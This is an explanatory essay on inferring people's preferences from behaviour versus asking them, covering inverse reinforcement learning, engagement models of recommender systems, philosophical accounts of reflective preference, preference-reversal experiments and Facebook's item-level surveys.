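# Asking people what they want on reflection instead of inferring it from their behaviour

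## What behaviour records and why it can mislead

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want. A video site uses it to choose the next clip, and a shop uses it to order search results. The evidence is usually a behavioural trace, a log of what a person did, such as a click, a purchase or the number of seconds a video stayed on screen. Researchers and some platforms also ask people, through surveys, stated goals, group deliberation and measures of well-being, because people often do things they would not endorse on reflection.

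Economists distinguish revealed preferences from stated preferences. An observer infers a revealed preference from a person's choices, assuming that people choose what they want. A person reports a stated preference when asked, whether or not they thought about it first. The two often agree. For example, someone who buys oat milk every week will usually say that they like it. When the two disagree, an observer needs some view of what causes the behaviour before concluding anything from it.

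### The expert assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the most explicit method for inferring wants from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm instead starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. When the observed agent is a person, the reward function represents that person's values.

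Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how their values produce their actions, including their mistakes. The usual assumption is that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, for their own values. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model near-optimal choice by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and when α is large they almost always choose the best option.

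When someone repeatedly chooses between the same two options, this model always assigns the higher value to the one they pick more often. If a person picks scrolling over sleep on nine nights out of ten, the model with α = 1 assigns scrolling a utility about 2.2 units higher than sleep (the natural logarithm of 9). A different positive α changes the size of the gap but not which option has the higher utility.

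Many recommender systems predict clicks or watch time and rank items by those predictions, without explicitly inferring a reward. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that such systems still rely on revealed preference, because their designers treat the predicted behaviour as a sign of what the user wants.

### One log, two explanations

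A person might scroll through a feed from eleven to midnight every night and then sleep too little. The log records only that at eleven each night, the person scrolled when they could have slept.

Suppose a person values an hour of scrolling at 10 and an extra hour of sleep at 6. They choose the option they value more, so they scroll every night. Now suppose they value scrolling at 6 and sleep at 10. The pleasure of scrolling comes at once, but the benefit of sleep comes the next day, and at eleven at night they give the next day's benefits only half their weight. Sleep then counts for only 5, so they still scroll every night.

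Whether the person values scrolling, or values sleep but scrolls anyway, both explanations predict the log perfectly, so by Bayes' rule another year of the same data wouldn't change the odds between them. But they call for opposite kinds of help. A better feed at eleven o'clock would suit someone who values scrolling, while someone who values sleep would be better off if the feed stopped.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) calls this difficulty an inversion problem. It arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly, so the state must be inferred from the behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar, which records only how long a sound takes to return. Converting that delay into a distance requires knowing the speed of sound at the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. The paper also gives the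 example of a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The pantry reliably replaces the milk, but it also replaces the small bags of Doritos, which the owner bought as a compromise with their own weak will, with larger and larger ones. More data would improve the pantry's predictions of what the owner will eat without revealing what the owner wants to eat.

A 2022 audit of Facebook found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked, users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. Those answers alone would prove little, since few people will tell a researcher that they prefer their own race. Two other findings are stronger evidence, and both suggest that quick, automatic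 clicking is a source of the bias. The auditors did not find the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, and time pressure appeared to increase the bias in a laboratory version of a recommender.

### Why more data and simpler theories do not settle it

Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine their values, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A more detailed log therefore can't settle what the night-scroller wants. If it shows the phone left in the kitchen on Sundays, that looks like the act of someone who would rather sleep, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

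Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a behaviour model, a rule that turns any reward function into a course of action, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p applied to R yields the observed behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always output the observed behaviour. The night-scroller could therefore value scrolling, sleep, or neither, and the record would look the same. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever a machine does without knowing which reward function is the person's, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

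A planner that ignores its rewards is silly, and the natural reply is to do what scientists do and prefer the simpler explanation. The paper's main result is that this does not work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits must generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. A few extra lines of code turn that description into any of these:

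- The person values nothing and acts out a fixed routine.
- The person values exactly what they do, at every moment, and does it.
- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and reliably picks the worst option.

All three are therefore close to the minimum length. The pair in which people value exactly what they do is revealed preference in its purest form. A rule of simplicity does favour it, but also favours its opposite, in which both the values and the planner are reversed. Sensible explanations can be reversed too, and doing so leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost no length.

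The explanation that most people would accept is longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is, in whom and when. For instance, it must explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last step qualitatively and call it a conjecture. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, because a language could be designed to give any chosen pair of preferences and decision process a short description. Neither caveat affects the basic theorem.

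Such a tie would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay that follows up the paper, describes a hypothetical rival to general relativity that makes identical predictions. No data could separate the two theories, and nobody would need to, since both predict equally well. A system meant to help the night-scroller, however, does need to separate the two explanations, because they call for different actions.

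Yet people infer one another's wants every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, and they argue that nobody could have derived these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Asking people requires assumptions too, because an answer is also behaviour. Interpreting it takes a report model, an assumption about how values produce answers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say they value changes with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Asking provides a second kind of evidence with different errors, and its usefulness depends on how well we understand those errors.

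### Noise, constraint and habit

The expert assumption can fail in several ways that need different remedies. Noise is the mildest failure, such as when a thumb slips or someone leaves a video running while they answer the door. If these errors are random, they average out over many observations, and the α in the formula already allows for them.

Constraints can make behaviour misleading even when the person has made no mistake. Suppose that the night-scroller works a late shift and would much rather see friends, but at eleven o'clock they are asleep. Scrolling is then the best option available, and an observer who concludes that the person values it highly is wrong. An IRL algorithm with a full description of the options could avoid that error, but a platform's log covers only what happened on the platform. Ignorance has a similar effect. In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent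 sets off for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed, and an observer who overlooks this false belief will misread the agent's preferences.

A ranking algorithm also partly determines the options people choose from. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which data on people's behaviour train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what they see, and what they see shapes their next behaviour. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants rated songs by unknown artists that the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but which ones varied widely between identical copies of the site, and quality (measured in a separate control condition) predicted popularity poorly. The downloads therefore reflected the ranking as well as the listeners' taste.

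The hardest case is maladaptive habit, where a person regularly acts against their own values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the person values. More data makes this error worse, because each cigarette looks like further evidence that the person likes smoking.

To capture such cases, they replace the expert with an agent who discounts the future hyperbolically. The simplest version multiplies the value of a benefit d days away by 1/(1 + d). Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The night-scroller's half weight on tomorrow is this formula with d = 1. A week ahead, the formula gives about 0.75 for scrolling and 1.11 for sleep, so the person can sincerely plan an early night and then abandon the plan that evening.

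Evans and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walks to restaurants. An agent heading for a vegetarian café comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. A more self-aware agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If every route passes a donut shop, even the self-aware agent may go straight to the nearest one, unless it values the café enough to walk past. From three episodes in which an agent chose donuts twice and the café once, their algorithm inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain one of the episodes only as noise. Human judges, who had earlier seen the agent choose the café, also rated temptation as the best explanation of the detour into the shop.

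A preference that a person mostly fails to act on can sometimes be inferred from their behaviour. This worked here because the researchers had included temptation among the possible explanations and the agent's behaviour varied. A log that shows the same hour of scrolling every night has no such variation.

### People who have not finished learning

Even a person with no bad habits may still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. An algorithm that assumes the viewer knew their preferences from the start will wrongly infer a preference for genres they were only trying out.

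Their theorems show that how much an observer can recover depends on how the viewer learns. If we assume only that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time, the observer can do well at identifying the best option by copying the viewer's most recent choice. But no algorithm can guarantee recovering how much the viewer likes each option. If the viewer chooses by the exponential formula above, using estimates of their own tastes that become accurate, the observer can work out strengths of preference, up to a fixed baseline, from how often the viewer chooses each option. Results for several intermediate cases remain conjectures.

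This makes logs more useful, since the learner no longer has to be an expert from the first day. But both versions assume that the learner eventually becomes one. Someone who has scrolled past midnight for five years and regrets it every morning is not getting closer to acting on their own values, so the theorems' guarantees don't apply to them.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the habit explanation into a model of a whole platform. A user meets a stream of items. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without deciding anything. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities describe the situation:

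- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the same time would be worth away from the platform.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still has an interest in more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, as one potato chip leads to another.

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to hook them. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and returns nothing. Hence:

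Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these values as the content becomes more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility to the reflective self |
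|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tracked only session length would see steady success until users abruptly left, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to quitting "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where utility reaches zero. The platform in their model is trying to make its users better off, but it goes wrong because it takes long sessions as a sign that they are.

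Session length alone doesn't show whether utility is rising or falling. Suppose a session starts at 5 items with a utility of 10. A platform could double it to 10 items by raising the span to 0.9, which would increase utility to 20, or by raising moreishness to about 0.83, which would reduce utility to 5.

Maximising engagement serves the reflective self under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no available content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value per item, the most engaging content is close to the best for the user. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. When the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

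An increase in moreishness is not always bad, because people often enjoy content that grips them. If each item's value in the example above rises from 3 towards 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, utility is highest at a moreishness of about 0.55. But engagement keeps rising until about 0.94, where utility is again zero.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that items come from a distribution that stays fixed during the session and that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. It also treats the reflective self's values as the person's real ones, which may conflict with some competing accounts of reflective preference.

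### The case for logs

Behavioural data still have large advantages. Platforms can record almost everything a user does, at little cost and without interrupting anyone, while surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, by Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate. The recorded choices also have real consequences. Someone who spends an hour on a feed gives up that hour, but can tell a survey that they would prefer documentaries without giving up anything. Researchers use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real. Much of daily life also involves no inner struggle, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar, predictable settings.

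Some recorded actions are also more informative than others. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It defines engagement as an action on an item, such as a click or a comment, and retention as the active choice to use the platform, which companies measure by counts such as daily active users. Participants generally found that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, mattered more for retention than quick ones. When YouTube began targeting watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later rose.

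The best evidence that engagement ranking retains users comes from experiments that remove it. In 2020 researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a near-chronological feed, and over three months the time they spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2018 Facebook test, where time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling, and a long-running Twitter comparison group whose members saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms at the workshop reported that retention also fell for months or years.

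The comparison in these experiments does not isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the normal feeds also used many other signals, including measures of quality. The chronological feed was not a neutral picture of what people want either. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University, it exposed users to more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though to less uncivil content on Facebook. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that the 2020 experiment could not measure how ranking changes what people post.

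Short trials can mislead even about retention, because they can favour a ranking that eventually drives people away. Facebook removed some quality terms, mainly those that penalised clickbait and ad-filled pages, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, it was less active.

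Lasting retention is better evidence, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it shows only that a visit is worth more to the user than staying away. A user with a utility of 1 returns just as a user with a utility of 10 does. Even this inference holds only if users foresee how long they will stay. Someone who opens the app each night intending to look for five minutes, but stays much longer, may come back for years and be worse off every time.

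## What makes a preference reflective or aspirational

A reflective preference is one that a person holds, or would endorse, after adequate thought and information. A stated preference may not meet this standard. If an app shows a pop-up at midnight asking "Are you enjoying this?", a user may tap "yes" as automatically as they swipe. Behaviour is sometimes more reflective than a stated answer. Someone who pays for software that locks their phone at eleven has probably thought harder about their evenings than someone who taps a button on a survey.

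Philosophers and recommender researchers disagree about what counts as adequate thought. Four accounts matter most for designing questions, and a question that suits one account can fail to measure what matters under another.

### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. He gave most weight to second-order volitions. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be your will, meaning the desire that actually moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to act on the craving. The doctor would then have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

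Frankfurt's main example is three addicts who all crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to win. The willing addict is glad of the craving and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, would do whatever was necessary to restore it if it weakened. The "wanton" addict has no view about which desire should win. All three would have the same record of drug use, so telling them apart would probably require asking them.

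*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this account to social media and argues that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls a preference about a preference a meta-preference. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes exercise and is unhappy about that has what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty hatred. They add that a person with a guilty pleasure does not necessarily want to lose it, so a survey that detects guilt does not show that the user wants less of the content.

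People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Two users might both come to like opera through a site's recommendations, but one might welcome the change while the other feels manipulated. Ashton and Franklin argue that tracing the causes of the change cannot distinguish these users, and that a system has to learn what each of them thinks of the change.

Frankfurt's account does not easily explain why a second-order desire should override a first-order one. Someone whose parents thought novels were a waste of time may wish they didn't want to read them, and that wish may deserve less trust than the desire to read. Asking whether the person endorses the wish raises the same problem for a third-order desire.

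### What a better-informed self would want

Other philosophers test a desire against the facts. Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton imagined a version of the person who has full knowledge and makes no mistakes in reasoning, and asked what that version would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

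Railton's wording matters because a person's informed self and actual self have different needs. A tourist who knew everything about a city would not need a guidebook, but would want their actual self to carry one.

Recent work on recommenders uses a more modest standard. In *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. For example, some users complain that online debate has become too heated but still click on content that provokes outrage. In the moment, they may underestimate how much the habit harms them over time, lack better options, or give in to an impulse.

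Nobody can have full information, but a designer can give people more facts, more options and time to think, and then ask them what they want. This makes considered preferences easier to study than the wants of an ideal self. However, someone has to decide how much information is "adequate" and how much self-control is "sufficient".

### Wanting a value one does not yet have

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. It bores her, and she may have to bribe herself to stay awake through a symphony. She cannot fully explain why the effort is worthwhile, because the real reason is the value of the music, which she will grasp only if she succeeds. Callard calls the reason she acts on now "proleptic", meaning that it stands in for a better reason she expects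 to understand later.

Ashton and Franklin give a smaller example, in which one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because of all the dishes this dislike rules out. They call this a conative preference, a preference about one's own future preferences. It resembles aspiration, but a person who already enjoys food has a fair idea of what enjoying mushrooms would be like, while the music student has a much weaker idea of what they aspire to.

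Aspiration creates a difficulty for the idealised accounts. A student may be deciding whether to try to love classical music. A fully informed version of her would apparently have to love it already to know what it is worth, and would then judge by a value that the student doesn't yet hold. A version that did not love it would not know its worth, which is the most relevant fact. We therefore cannot use full information to determine, from the student's own point of view, whether she should try. In practice she relies on people who have already made the change.

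### One evening, four recommendations

Suppose Dana spends her evenings watching celebrity gossip on a video site. Her father taught her that serious people watch the news, and when she sits down, she wants to act on her desire for the news. On Frankfurt's account, the site should show her the news.

Dana's considered preference is to take a cooking course, because she would choose it if she had a wider choice of programmes, knew how each would leave her feeling and had the self-control to act on that knowledge. She is slowly losing her hearing, but neither she nor the site knows this. The idealised account is based on what a fully informed Dana would want her to do, which is to start learning sign language now.

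Dana also goes to a poetry class on Thursdays. She is usually bored, but she believes the others hear something in the poems, and she would like to hear it too. A site that served her aspiration would offer her poetry she doesn't enjoy yet. Her wish to love poetry is also a second-order desire, but it isn't the one she wants to base her evenings on.

Asking Dana different questions would lead to different programmes. If the site asked what she wishes she wanted to watch, she would probably say the news, and if it asked what she would like to learn to love, she would say poetry. The site could discover the cooking course only by letting her try several things and then asking. No question would reveal her need for sign language, because she doesn't know the fact that makes it necessary.

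*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar disagreement as a fictional meeting at a technology company. One executive wants to combine engagement with users' reports of whether they are doing what they most want to do at that moment. Another wants to minimise the regret users feel when they review their past activity. The company's ethicist replies that people may feel no regret because they don't know what they missed, and suggests learning from similar users with more experience of life. That is a practical substitute for an all-knowing self and could also help an aspirant, but it replaces the user's own judgement with other people's.

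### Does the question create the answer?

These accounts differ over which preference to look for, but many experiments raise the possibility that people often have no preference until they are asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering. Slovic illustrates the idea with a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

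In one of the best-known experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair, in chips worth 25 cents each, was:

- A safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- A long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Participants chose between a safe bet and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

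This pattern can cost people money. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buy the safe bet back for 8. They have then lost 4 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in the pattern and could keep losing money this way.

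The reversals probably happen because asking people for a price draws their attention to the amounts of money, while asking them to choose makes them give more weight to the chances of winning. When researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and tested thirteen alternative explanations, including that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study, but the reversals remained. More recently, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, again found that people's risk preferences reversed with the method used to elicit them.

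These reversals are more than errors in measuring a fixed preference. When people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, nothing in the data shows which ranking is the real one. James Bettman and colleagues extended the argument to consumers, who have limited attention and build their preferences using whatever strategy suits the task. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. They also cite research showing that making a choice changes later preferences most when the original preferences were weak or uncertain. Aspirations are uncertain by nature, so questions may shape them especially easily.

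### Is there an inner rational agent?

Economists who accept that people's choices are inconsistent often treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this practice "preference purification", and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) attack it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made "nudging" popular, imagine what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

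Infante and colleagues begin with a well-known experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for, gave a median of $7.12. Both groups could end up with either a mug or some money. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

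The purifier needs a corrected preference that doesn't depend on how the options are presented. Infante and colleagues argue that better reasoning need not produce one. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's willpower and a memory that holds every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better for him, he still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent option, and he makes no error of reasoning by following it.

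An economist who insists that Joe "really" prefers one of the two must suppose that inside him is a perfectly consistent chooser, cut off from the world by a faulty psychological shell. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology provides no basis for this inner rational agent. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one does not provide one either. The slow system evolved later and may exist mainly to support the fast one, so we cannot assume that it has a complete set of preferences of its own. The same doubt applies to any model that pairs an impulsive self with a reflective self that always knows what it wants.

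Hausman defines a preference as how a person ranks two things after thinking about everything they consider relevant to the value of each. This describes a reflective preference well, but he accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs unranked.

### Settling for what people endorse

One reply is that an interviewer can seek a judgement that the person endorses under stated conditions, such as after a day's thought and with the main facts in front of them, without claiming that the judgement existed beforehand. Brown describes a lawyer who took up her career to please her parents. She comes to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself doing this work. The question helped create the desire, but she endorses it on reflection, and it would be odd to dismiss it because of how it began.

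This partly answers the first objection. But if the colleague had asked whether she had ever thought of becoming a judge, she might have endorsed that instead. Her endorsement carries more weight if she would also have reached it in other ways.

The statistician Leonard Savage provides a real example of the difficulty. He considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
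- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Like many people, Savage preferred the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then pictured the outcomes as 100 lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, and the other 11 offer the same prizes in both choices. So he asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to the $500,000 option in the second choice and said that he had corrected an error.

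Savage reflected about as carefully as anyone could and endorsed the result, but Infante and colleagues point out that nothing shows his answer was the only correct one. He could have become just as consistent by keeping his second preference and changing his first. An interviewer who guides people's reflection therefore has some control over which preferences they settle on.

Infante and colleagues allow a version of this reply. They do not object to an economist who "regularises" inconsistent preferences, adjusting them to fit a model without claiming to have found something latent in the person. A doctor might do this when deciding for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. But they add that an economist who does this can no longer claim to be correcting people's errors or helping them choose better.

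An economist who simulates a flawless Joe needs a theory of what that Joe would want. Asking avoids this problem, because an interviewer can show the actual Joe his conflicting answers and let him decide between them. His decision has some authority because he made it, but it doesn't uncover what he wanted all along, and he may decide differently next month.

### Relying on answers that stay the same

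The other reply is that some answers do not change with the wording or the occasion. Infante and colleagues agree that buyers of electricity would rather pay less for the same supply, even though many choose a more expensive tariff when the tariffs are complicated. Even the casino reversals disappeared in markets where participants repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. The participants may have discovered what they wanted, or the penalties may have trained them to be consistent.

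The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a stability rule that accepts a ranking only if it holds however the options are presented. If someone would value a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the rule ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but gives no ranking for amounts between the two valuations. The rule needs no inner agent. Its weakness is that it gives no ranking when a person's answers conflict, as when someone says at breakfast that they want to sleep at eleven, and at eleven says that they want to keep scrolling. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people make when something impairs their attention or self-control, but anyone who discards the eleven o'clock answer has already decided which answer counts.

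In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested whether preferences stay stable over time. They asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as the commute and the salary, and then to choose between two imaginary offers. By the time the students had decided, their ratings had shifted in favour of the job they chose. A week later, their ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to about their original level. In a second experiment, with 82 students, these ratings returned within 15 minutes.

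The result suggests that people have fairly steady views that a decision temporarily distorts, and that a survey should avoid asking in the middle of a decision. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the students answered the same questions in the same format before the choice and a week after it. The study therefore shows that answers can be stable over time, but doesn't test whether they are stable across wordings. The students' ratings of how important each feature was also didn't fully recover. For features that counted against the chosen job, importance fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8 and was only 4.75 a week later.

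Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. The claim is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it. They also note that a serious illness can change meta-preferences too.

The replies work only for some preferences. When a person gives the same answer at different times, to different wordings of the question, and after hearing the opposing case, it is reasonable to act on that answer, whether or not they have an inner rational agent. When the answers vary, more careful questioning may not reveal the correct one, because there may not be one. A system can then leave the options unranked or let the person decide which answer it should follow.

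### Matching questions to accounts

No instrument measures any of the four accounts exactly, but each of the main ways of asking comes closer to some than to others. A well-being scale fits worst, because it measures how someone's life is going rather than what they want. Hausman argues that satisfying a person's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is not the same as well-being.

| Instrument | Closest account | What is missing |
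|---|---|---|
| Item survey ("Is this post worth your time?") | Considered preference | The user judges the item without new information or other options |
| Hindsight rating ("Are you glad you spent the hour this way?") | Idealised desire | The user knows how the hour went, but not how the alternatives would have gone |
| Stated goal ("What would you like to watch less of, or learn to enjoy?") | Second-order desire, or aspiration if the goal is to acquire a new value | The goal may reflect guilt or someone else's expectations |
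| Deliberation (discussion with evidence and opposing views) | Considered preference | The organisers choose the evidence and can influence where people end up |
| Well-being scale ("How satisfied are you with your life?") | None directly, though it can help to check whether acting on a preference did any good | The answer does not identify what the person wants, and it depends on what has their attention at the time |

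## Surveys about single items

An item-level survey asks someone about one piece of content, usually soon after they have seen it. These surveys suit ranking systems, which also score one item at a time, because a predicted answer can go straight into the score that decides what a person sees next. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Some of the workshop's findings rest on unpublished company experience.

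### From a question to a ranking score

A platform can ask about only a tiny share of what it shows, because every question interrupts somebody. It therefore uses the answers it gets to predict the answers it would have got elsewhere:

1. It draws a random sample of views.
2. It asks one question about the item the person has just seen.
3. It trains a model to predict the answer from information it has about every view, such as the topic, the person's history and how likely they are to "like" the item.
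4. It runs the model on every item it might show next and adds the prediction to the item's ranking score.

In behavioural data, a small fraction of users produces most of the clicks and comments, and some people report or block content strategically to influence what others see. Surveying a random sample of users corrects for this because nobody can volunteer, although the people who answer may still differ from those who ignore the survey. A survey question can also clarify what a logged action meant. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who "likes" a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may be interested in the awards, the artist or the dress.

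In the last step, the platform decides how much weight to give the predicted answer. Suppose a video site predicts a 70% chance that Dana, the viewer of celebrity gossip from the previous section, will finish a gossip clip and a 30% chance that she would call it worth her time. For a cooking lesson, the figures are 50% and 60%. If the site scores each video as the first probability plus w times the second, the clip gets 0.70 + 0.30w and the lesson gets 0.50 + 0.60w. The lesson ranks first only if w is greater than two-thirds. With a smaller weight, the site would still show her the gossip first even if it predicted her answers perfectly.

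In practice the predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Such a model can still be useful for choosing from a large pool. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the tenth of items with the highest predictions will get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average. But the model is poor at predicting whether a particular person will value a particular item. Several platforms also found that their models worked better for some topics and users than for others, so they might need to collect extra answers where the models did badly.

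### Facebook's questions

By 2016, Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate individual stories. Zhang and Chen, in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, give the question as "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?", with answers from one to five stars. People reported a better experience when the top stories were ones they were likely both to rate highly and to engage with, so Facebook began to combine predictions of ratings and engagement. Zhang and Chen warned publishers that their traffic might fall if the rate at which people clicked on their stories didn't match how much people said they wanted to see them.

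In 2019 Facebook started asking people whether posts were worth their time. Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that the company would use the answers to rank links, and three months later Facebook extended this to photos and videos. It also asked people to name their closest friends, then looked for behaviour associated with being named, such as appearing in the same photos. In 2020 it began using surveys, together with records of which posts people hid or reported, to predict what they would not want to see.

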